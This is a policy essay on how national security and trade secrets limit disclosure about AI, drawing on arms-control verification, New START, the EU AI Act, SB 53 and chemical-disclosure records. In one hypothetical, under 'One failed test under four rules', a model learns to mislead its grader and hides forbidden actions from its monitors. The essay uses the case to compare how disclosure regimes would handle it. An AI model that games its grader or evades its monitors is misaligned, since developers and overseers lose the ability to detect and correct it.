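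Withholding information about AI risks may frighten people more than disclosing it. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the panel that he had seen fear take hold quickly when facts were missing or distorted. As a politician, he had an interest in promoting the panel, but research on disasters partly supports him. Sociologists since Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s have found that mass panic is rare and that people given a clear warning mostly help one another. False warnings are a more realistic worry. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. An agency that issues AI warnings should write its correction message in advance.

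Information overload is the easiest of the three problems to reduce. The Aarhus Convention requires urgent warnings only for people who may be affected, and an AI agency could text the customers of a compromised service and put everything else in a searchable archive. Labels are harder to limit. If nearly every document soon involves some AI, people will learn very little from a label on each one.

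## National security as a limit on disclosure

Governments are reluctant to disclose how their armies and intelligence services use AI, and most AI transparency rules let them withhold this information. Some of this secrecy prevents real harm, but some of it only hides from a country's own citizens what its rivals already know.

### Three kinds of harm

Disclosure can show a rival how strong or weak a state is, help someone attack a particular place or system, or spread a dangerous method to people who would not have found it themselves. These harms last for different lengths of time. A software flaw stops being dangerous once it is repaired, and a chip shortage matters only until the state buys more chips, but a dangerous method cannot be withdrawn once it is published.

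| Information | Main harm | What rivals probably know already |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in large commercial data centres | Shows strength | Much of it, from satellite images, sales and company announcements |
| Share of chips reserved for military work | Shows strength or weakness | Little |
| Location of a large data centre | Helps attackers | Nearly always known |
| Guards, backup power, network layout, unrepaired flaws | Helps attackers | Little |
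| Training code and unpublished methods | Spreads methods | Some, through papers and staff who change jobs |
| Ways to make a model help with a pathogen | Spreads methods | Varies |
| Release dates, safety policies, names of outside testers | Usually none | Already public |

Publishing monthly figures for a hundred data centres may help a rival, even if declaring one visible site would reveal little. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, points out that even reports of chip use alone could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Officials therefore have to judge each disclosure together with everything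 else a rival can collect, which also gives them an excuse to classify almost anything.

### How much inspection an agreement needs, and how much it can bear

Rival states could both save money by agreeing to stop arming against each other, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let inspectors look wherever they like because the inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement that would help the other side in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing unrestricted inspections.

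In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches for it. An agreement saves both the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer part of that saving as a reward for compliance. The other state loses the reward if inspectors catch it cheating. It also loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons soon become obvious. Without the model's discount for later payoffs, the state will comply if

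[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and k is what the cheater gives up by trying.

With invented values of 10 for the reward, 40 for the gain from success, 1 for the cost of trying and 20% for the chance of success, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. The left-hand side is 2 + 8τ, so the state complies only if monitoring detects at least 62.5% of attempts.

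Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn enough, their government may do better by attacking or outbuilding the inspected state than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse to let them in. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection detects enough cheating without making betrayal worthwhile. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting government:

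| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Value of betrayal if data centres are purely commercial | Value of betrayal if they also do military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 8 | 8 |
| Announced visits | 50% | 10 | 16 |
| Short-notice visits | 70% | 14 | 26 |
| Permanent inspectors with chip logs | 95% | 24 | 45 |

Short-notice visits work for commercial data centres, because their 70% detection rate exceeds the required 62.5% and betrayal is worth only 14. When the same data centres are also used for military work, the host can safely accept nothing more intrusive than announced visits, which detect too little for an agreement.

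A small rise in the chance of successful cheating can also make the commercial agreement unworkable. If that chance goes from 20% to 25%, monitoring must detect about 87% of attempts. Only permanent inspectors can detect that many, and they learn too much. More efficient training could raise the chance of successful cheating, since a hidden cluster would need less time to produce a dangerous model.

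In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspections expose nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. This strong claim assumes that both governments weigh their interests rationally and want a bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before discussing enforcement is useful.

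### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, and the clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's safety, and his palaces were large enough to hold forbidden work. Inspecting either would have shown the United States how to reach him at a time when it was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether a request from inspectors would endanger the regime. The United States mostly read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and it invaded in 2003.

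Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them under construction. Checking aircraft factories and reserves of soldiers would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how little it had. The head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

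In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded by then that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

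These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman selected them, and other explanations are possible. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos that were clearly distinct from space centres. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so even the theory's supporters have not settled which change mattered more.

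Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is in use everywhere. They applied these two tests to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

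| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, with spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 |

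States have reached almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose information on military and civilian space systems and create an unacceptable risk.

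Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone" for arms control, because the differences between military and civilian AI systems are hidden in their software and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that this would detect violations only after the damage was done.

Their forecast is plausible for finished models, though AI was not among the 24 technologies they tested. It is less plausible for large training runs, because a rule against every run above a certain size doesn't require inspectors to separate military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could not tell an army's trucks from a farmer's but could have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easy to check but economically ruinous. The MIRI draft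 accepts economic losses of this kind for AI.

Daley places large AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology. Their size and power use make them easy to find, but one cluster can do commercial, intelligence and military work in the same week. Counting chips under a treaty could therefore reveal fairly few secrets, while checking what the chips are doing would reveal many more.

Experts can't settle how much checking is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, not seismology. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly cite every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

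### Protecting the source of an accusation

A state that catches another cheating may keep quiet about it. If it publishes an intercepted message, the other side will change its codes, and if it publishes what an agent reported, the agent may die. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often want to expose violations but hold back to protect their sources, and that an international organisation can help if it can receive intelligence, act on it and keep it secret.

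Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the IAEA, which improved its handling of intelligence after missing Iraq's secret programme. They found that states then shared more intelligence with the agency and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to credit to the agency, because the Cold War was ending and several governments gave up weapons programmes for their own reasons. In February 1993, the IAEA's governing board saw American satellite photographs of sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The agency could then use evidence that Washington had not published to support a demand for access.

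An earlier article by the same two scholars, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argues that publicity can also encourage cheating. A government that learns how many others are breaking a rule may decide it would be foolish to keep obeying. This is a reason for an agency to investigate quietly at first. But a state that supplies secret evidence also chooses which violations the agency hears about, and the accused can't easily challenge evidence it isn't allowed to see.

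An AI agency would depend on intelligence from governments and anonymous reports from employees to find hidden clusters. Under the MIRI draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, a special division would receive this information and have to protect the secrets of both groups. Inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the treaty. Iraq's experience shows why states might doubt such promises, so both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the team.

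### Detailed data for a rival, totals for the public

For years, the United States and Russia shared information about their nuclear forces with each other that they did not share with the public. Their New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year they exchanged a database that listed missiles, launchers and bombers, each with its base and an identifying number. Between exchanges they notified each other when something moved or changed, sending more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

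The public received far less. Each government could publish facts about its own weapons and the overall totals for both countries, but it needed the other's agreement to release anything else it had learned. In September 2022, the totals were 1,420 deployed American warheads and 1,549 Russian ones. These figures showed the public that both countries were within the limit without revealing the weapons' locations to other countries.

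Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that if the two governments could tell each other where their nuclear weapons were based, they could probably accept disclosing the locations of data centres. He also found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. Each country also had submarines at sea that the other could not find, so neither could win a war by knowing where the other's silos were. A state whose lead in AI depended on three or four data centres would have no such reserve. But the data centres' locations would rarely be secret, and a treaty could exempt their defences and workloads from disclosure.

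New START also shows how quickly a data exchange can end. It survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Washington withheld its own data in response. The treaty allowed only one extension and expired on 5 February 2026, so neither country now owes the other any data under it.

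### Exemptions for defence and national security

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence outright. It also lets states exempt other national security activities, such as intelligence work, on the condition that these respect international law and the states' own democratic institutions. The R Street Institute describes a similar condition on the defence exclusion, but the defence clause contains none. Armies must still obey the laws of war, which apply independently of the convention.

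The convention covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and each government decides for itself when it is. A government that used AI to watch protesters could call this a security matter, and it would then not have to report the surveillance to the other members.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A developer that sells the same model to banks and to an army must still make the Act's ordinary disclosures. If police later adopt a system built for soldiers, the Act begins to apply to that use. A model trained only for a defence ministry would probably be exempt too. The exemption mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models, but EU law leaves national security to each member state in any case.

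The AI Act also allows partial disclosure for some sensitive uses. High-risk systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a non-public section of the EU's database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. California's SB 53 similarly lets a developer remove material from a published safety document to protect US national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the complete text for five years. Both arrangements leave a record that officials can check later, which a full exemption may not.

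National security exemptions will cover more AI use as armies and foreign ministries buy more AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that governments and their suppliers both have reasons to stay silent about AI used in diplomacy and war, so the most consequential uses are the least visible. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 research papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for these uses. Their search could not count secret evaluations, which may be better than the public ones. They suggest that suppliers write redacted system cards and that outsiders test models on fictional crises, which would show how a model behaves without revealing a real negotiation.

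### Limited notice of military uses

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower duty within each country. A government that authorised an autonomous cyber weapon for an attack that might affect civilian infrastructure would have 72 hours to notify a committee of its legislature. The notice would confirm that officials had identified who was responsible and weighed the likely harm. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the classified evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted finding. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

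A study of oversight bodies in six democracies concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Australia's committee may not review particular operations. Britain's generally cannot consider an ongoing operation, and the prime minister has a say in whether one counts as ongoing. The US intelligence committees could receive a notice, but only for operations run under intelligence law. Other committees learn of US military cyber operations in a quarterly briefing, although they must be told within 48 hours of a raid to kill or capture a named person.

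Malik and colleagues did the legal coding themselves and checked it with language models, so specialists in each country's law may disagree with parts of it. They take their remedy partly from Canada, where a minister can postpone a review that would cause harm but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. They would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that a record exists outside the government.

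This proposal would reassure citizens more than rivals, since no foreign government would see the notice. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare to each other in advance any training run above a set size, and a joint secretariat would compare the declarations with records of chip use. If military runs had to be declared too, each government would learn that the other was training something large, but the declaration would not have to give its purpose. Governments might accept this sooner than a duty to describe their military AI, because it would reduce the chance of a surprise without revealing any plans.

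### Duties to keep information secret

Some proposals would forbid disclosure instead of requiring it. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, including work on better chips and ways to spread training across ordinary computers. The agency would sort this research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody in a member state could carry out, fund, teach or publish. A scientist who accidentally produced a banned result would report it through a secure national channel, and the agency would receive a copy.

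The draft's annotations on If Anyone Builds It cite American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person never worked for the government. The government has also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article.

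Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011, when a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its recommendation the next year, and both papers appeared in full. Nobody had worked out how to share the details only with the health officials who needed them.

Secrecy is most useful when few people know a method and others would struggle to rediscover it. Some AI methods may meet both conditions for a few months. But thousands of researchers work on making training more efficient, and some of their ideas can be explained in a paragraph. A publication ban would also stop outsiders from finding mistakes in the unpublished work, including mistakes that affect safety.

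The MIRI draft's demand for training code creates a risk of theft. The draft would add to that risk by sending controlled research and accidental discoveries to a division of the agency where every member state has a representative. Here too, the details could stay in the country where the discovery happened.

### Openness and the race to build stronger AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known analysis of these choices in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected most openness to benefit society in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He also saw lasting benefits in openness about goals and safety techniques, which could calm fears about a developer's intentions and help its competitors avoid accidents.

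Bostrom was more worried about openness in source code, science, and possibly capabilities. If every developer can copy the leader's work, the leader has too short a head start to spend six months on safety. Openness would then make a close race more likely at the most dangerous time. But secrecy could let one company or government get so far ahead that it controlled the technology alone, which he also considered a danger.

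Even if a declaration to an agency reveals no code, it can affect a race to develop AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it must give up to catch up. The result depends on the winner taking everything and on the teams being unable to make a binding agreement. A treaty would try to change the second condition.

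The opposite argument is that states race hardest when they imagine the worst about their rivals. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviets had only a few. The discovery ended the fear of a "missile gap" but not the American build-up, which went on to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It also exposed Soviet weakness, which historians count among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

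For AI, too, the effect of disclosure probably depends on who is ahead and by how much. Daley argues that two states might both welcome advance warning if neither expects a small lead to last. A leader that believes it can turn its advantage into permanent dominance has no reason to warn anyone, although the state behind would gladly accept an agreement. Negotiators would therefore do better to seek declarations while the outcome of the race is uncertain. They could ask for chip totals, safety measures and the dates of large training runs. This information can correct exaggerated fears without helping anyone copy a model.

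## Trade secrets as a limit on disclosure

Developers also worry about copying, though more by competitors than by foreign militaries. A training method that took two years of experiments to find loses much of its value once a rival can read about it. Most countries protect such information by law, and most AI disclosure rules make an exception for it. The exceptions differ mainly in who decides whether something is a trade secret.

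### What the law protects

Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards for members of the World Trade Organization, protects information that meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with such information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, contain much the same test.

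A trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent. The law forbids theft and breaches of confidence, but a competitor may use a method that it discovers independently or works out from a product it has bought. In return, the protection has no expiry date and the owner doesn't have to register anything, so outsiders can't look up which secrets a company has.

A trade secret can remain protected after a developer discloses it to a regulator, because the test is whether people in the field generally know the information. Developers already share secrets with lawyers and cloud providers under confidentiality agreements, and an official with a legal duty of confidentiality is in a similar position. Publication does end the protection, because competitors do nothing wrong by reading a public document.

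TRIPS requires governments to protect the unpublished test data they demand before approving medicines or farm chemicals made with new substances. They must guard the data against unfair commercial use, but may disclose it where necessary to protect the public. The rule doesn't cover AI, but it shows that trade law already accepts a safety exception for test results.

In the United States, the Constitution can limit forced disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes data it promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no such claim for pesticide data it submitted after a 1978 law gave companies notice that officials might release such data. But notice isn't always enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients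 of each cigarette brand.

xAI made a similar argument in December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets in very general terms.

Some trade agreements also restrict what governments can demand. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can't require access to source code as a condition for selling software from another member country. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks. A treaty that required routine collection of code, as MIRI's draft would, might need an exception from such clauses.

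### What is sensitive in AI documents

Developers have a commercial argument for withholding almost anything, but some of these arguments are much better than others.

| Information | Developers' argument | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it | Very strong |
| Code | It saves a rival years of engineering | Strong |
| Training methods | They show what works, and which expensive failures to avoid | Strong while few people know the method |
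| Data sources | They reveal how the developer chooses data and whom it pays | Strong for selection rules and private collections, weak for public websites |
| Training compute | Rivals can estimate costs and efficiency | Moderate, and weaker as the model ages |
| Safety test results | They may reveal methods, and customers may misread them | Weak for the result, stronger for the details |
| Incidents | Reports may expose customers and security arrangements | Weak for the fact that something happened |

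In *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, an article for a law firm, Maienza argues that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, not in the source code. Disclosing a single figure for training compute can therefore help a rival. If the rival needed 1e26 FLOP to reach a level of performance and learns that another developer reached it with 5e25, it knows that a method twice as efficient exists and is worth looking for.

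Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that large collections of public web pages will rarely qualify as trade secrets in the EU, because they are too diffuse and anyone in the field could obtain them. European courts have repeatedly rejected vague claims, such as one that "all company information" is secret. The rules a developer uses to select pages are more likely to qualify, as are private collections such as annotated medical images. Margoni and King doubt that a rival could work out the selection rules from a list of datasets, since many filters could produce a similar list.

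The argument that a list of training data is a trade secret depends on how much detail the list contains. TRIPS can protect a precise combination of items even when each item is well known. A list of a thousand websites, with the share of training data taken from each, might therefore be a trade secret. The EU's template requires developers to name the websites that supplied the most material, which can be more than a thousand for a large developer, but it doesn't require them to disclose the share taken from each.

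Test results and incidents fit the legal definition of a trade secret least well. A developer that publishes an alarming result may lose sales because customers have learned something true about the product, not because a competitor can use the information. The law isn't entirely clear, though, because the preamble to the EU directive describes commercial value broadly enough for a company to argue that any harm to its business interests counts.

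### Redaction by the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts to protect trade secrets must explain the redaction and keep the full text, just as it must when it redacts for national security.

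Nobody has to approve a redaction, and the statute gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general can sue a large developer whose document doesn't comply, but would first need some reason to suspect the redacted text.

Companies were unsure how to use the rule even before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). One difficulty is that a safety report may contain other companies' secrets. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but that some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary. A developer might then claim that it has to redact a supplier's secrets to comply with other laws. The law firm ZwillGen warns against redacting so much that the document no longer serves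 its purpose.

SB 53 lets developers decide how much to say about their tests, so they can often avoid having to explain redactions by writing less in the first place. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they have no such sign when a developer left something out from the start. The duty to explain therefore falls mainly on companies that write detailed reports and then remove parts of them.

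### Confidentiality for the authority

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must request only the information they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the Code of Practice, developers can therefore give the AI Office a complete safety framework that they would never publish.

Margoni and King stress that Article 78 limits what officials may pass on but doesn't cancel a developer's own duty to publish. The article also makes exceptions for the situations listed in the Trade Secrets Directive, which include exposing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. They argue that the AI Office, not developers, should decide what is secret. The Office would examine each claim and give a reasoned decision, which a court could review.

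Margoni and King base this on two judgments about other laws. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated assessment because the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company must at least give the disputed information to an authority or court, which would decide how much the customer could see. In *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case about public contracts, the court held that officials can't simply accept a bidder's word that information is secret. If the information is secret, officials must still disclose its essential content in neutral form as far as possible. Both judgments support Margoni and King's view, but no EU court has yet applied them to Article 78.

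An international agency would have trouble obtaining information that Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects. The article lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. It doesn't mention international organisations, so the EU would probably have to settle the agency's access in the treaty that created it.

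### A list of what can never be secret

Article 21 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* lets a company seeking to export a modified organism mark parts of its application as confidential. The importing state can ask for reasons. If it disagrees that the information is confidential, it must tell the company and allow consultation and an internal review before disclosing it.

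Four items can't be confidential: the applicant's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and the methods and plans for responding to an emergency. An AI treaty could adopt all four with little change, and could add to the list the fact that an incident has occurred.

The Cartagena list has a gap that an AI treaty should not copy. If an applicant withdraws, the state must keep protecting its commercial information, even where the two disagree about whether it is confidential, and this protection takes priority over the four items on the list. Under the same rule for AI, a developer that cancelled a release because the model was too dangerous could claim secrecy for the whole assessment. The public would lose the summary for the kind of model it most needed to hear about, since the developer might still be using the model internally.

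The Aarhus Convention relies more on judgement. An authority may refuse to release commercial information if the law keeps it confidential to protect a legitimate economic interest, but must disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. The convention also requires authorities to interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly and to consider the public interest in disclosure, as noted in training slides from Dataharvest (2021), a conference for investigative journalists.

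EU courts have interpreted "emissions" broadly. A Dutch bee charity's request for data on Bayer's pesticides led to a 2016 Court of Justice ruling that emissions include the foreseeable release of a pesticide in normal use. The court also held that the public may see information that lets it check the official assessment. In 2019 a lower EU court applied this reasoning to unpublished studies on the weedkiller glyphosate and overturned the food safety agency's refusal to release them.

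The nearest AI equivalent to information about emissions would be information about how a model affects people outside the company, including harmful outputs, break-ins and tests of how the model is likely to behave after release. A treaty would have to define this category, because a court could hardly extend the word "emissions" to a chatbot's answers.

### One failed test under four rules

Suppose a developer discovers that it can halve its training costs by having a model write and grade its own exercises, a method no rival knows. The developer tests the new model before release and finds that it hides forbidden actions from its monitors in 60 of 500 trials (12%), compared with 1% for earlier models. The staff conclude that the model learned to mislead its grader and now misleads the monitors too. A full report of the failure would have to explain this cause, which would reveal the method.

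| Rule | Does the public learn of the failure? | Does it learn the method? | Who checks the secrecy claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably, in as much detail as the developer chooses | No | Nobody, unless the attorney general investigates |
| EU AI Act and Code | Only if it appears in the developer's public summary | No | The AI Office, which has the full report |
| Cartagena-style list | Yes, in the summary of the risk assessment | Only if the authority rejects the claim | The authority, after consulting the developer |
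| Aarhus-style test | Yes, if the result counts as an "emission" | Only if the public interest outweighs the harm | The authority, then usually a court or review body |

In California, the developer could publish the 12% figure and black out the explanation. Or it could argue that the figure itself would point rivals to the method, withhold it, and say only that the test "identified areas for improvement". That summary might break the ban on misleading statements, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

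The Cartagena approach is better at getting the 12% to the public, because the developer can't claim secrecy for the summary. It doesn't help much with the method, which is a real trade secret but also a warning, since another developer may be about to make the same discovery and the same mistake. An authority with the full report could tell other developers to test for deception whenever a model grades its own training exercises. This would reveal part of the idea but not how to make it work. I think this is a fair compromise, although the first developer would object.

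### How often companies claim too much

The best evidence on secrecy claims comes from chemical disclosures. In 2011 two groups of American state regulators opened FracFocus, a website where oil and gas companies list the chemicals they pump into wells. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed about 39,000 of these disclosures in 2015. Companies had withheld at least one ingredient as confidential in more than 70% of them, and 11% of all ingredient entries. Katherine Konschnik and Archana Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, examined over 96,000 forms filed by April 2015 and found that companies had withheld 16.5% of entries.

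They also found that the share was about four times lower when a company listed all the chemicals in a well together, without linking each one to a commercial product. The public could still see what had gone into the ground, but competitors could no longer copy a particular product's recipe. Companies chose the format themselves, so the lower share may only reflect that more open companies preferred the combined list. Even so, changing the form seems an easy way to reduce secrecy claims. On an AI disclosure form, developers could similarly list all of a model's safety failures together, without linking each to a stage of training.

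The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that about 95% of companies' notices of new chemicals contained some confidentiality claim. That rate alone doesn't prove that companies were overclaiming, since some recipes are valuable. Better evidence is that companies withdrew nearly all the claims the EPA challenged. However, the EPA had the resources to challenge only about 14 submissions a year and presumably picked the most doubtful claims, so the rest may have been sounder.

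From the start, the Toxics Release Inventory required any plant that wanted to hide a chemical's name to justify this to the EPA when it filed its report. The plant still had to disclose the amount released, and it risked a $25,000 fine for a frivolous claim. According to the EPA, fewer than 1% of plants asked to keep a chemical's name secret. Plants reported less sensitive information to the inventory than companies did to FracFocus, because a list of what leaves a factory reveals less than a list of what goes into a product. But I think the gap between 1% and 70% is too large for that to be the only reason.

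In 2016 Congress tightened the rules on keeping information about chemicals secret. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and many claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The EPA must review the claims that would keep a chemical's identity secret and at least a quarter of the others.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AI safety documents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could obstruct the AI Act by claiming secrecy for basic features of their systems, but gave no figures. SB 53's duty to describe redactions should eventually make a count possible in California. That count would exclude anything developers omitted without marking a redaction, so a low number would be weak evidence that they withheld little.

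### The biological weapons protocol

Worries about trade secrets also contributed to the failure of the 1995 to 2001 negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The chairman's final draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

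American drug companies opposed the routine visits. A company's most valuable property may be a microbe strain that it has spent years improving, and a visitor could carry away enough of it on a swab to grow more. Someone who steals a strain, like someone who steals model weights, has the product itself. The draft let hosts restrict access to protect their secrets, and several governments reported after trial visits that this could work, but the American industry remained unconvinced.

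The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and business secrets. The United States also wanted to keep export controls on biological equipment, which Iran and several other developing countries hoped to weaken. Daley lists the same three disputes, over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and exports, and adds that the nature of biotechnology made them harder to settle.

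It is hard to say how much the companies' objections mattered. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A government with such projects had its own reasons to keep inspectors out, and commercial secrecy was an easier reason to give in public.

The chemical industry, by contrast, had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years earlier. American manufacturers helped negotiators draft it, opened plants for trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join, so manufacturers stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be wise to involve developers early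 and to ensure that developers lose money if their countries don't join.

### Incentives to invent and to hide

The economic case for secrecy is that companies won't pay for discoveries that competitors can immediately copy. Suppose a training method costs $60 million to develop and earns its inventor an extra $10 million a month until rivals have it. If rivals need 12 months to find it themselves, the inventor earns $120 million, for a profit of $60 million. If the inventor has to publish the method and rivals adopt it within two months, it earns $20 million and loses $40 million. A sensible company would skip the research or do it in a country that doesn't require publication.

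This argument supports delayed disclosure better than permanent secrecy. In the example, publishing the method after 12 months would not harm the inventor, because its rivals would have it by then. Some methods stay secret for much longer, so a fixed delay would still harm a few inventors.

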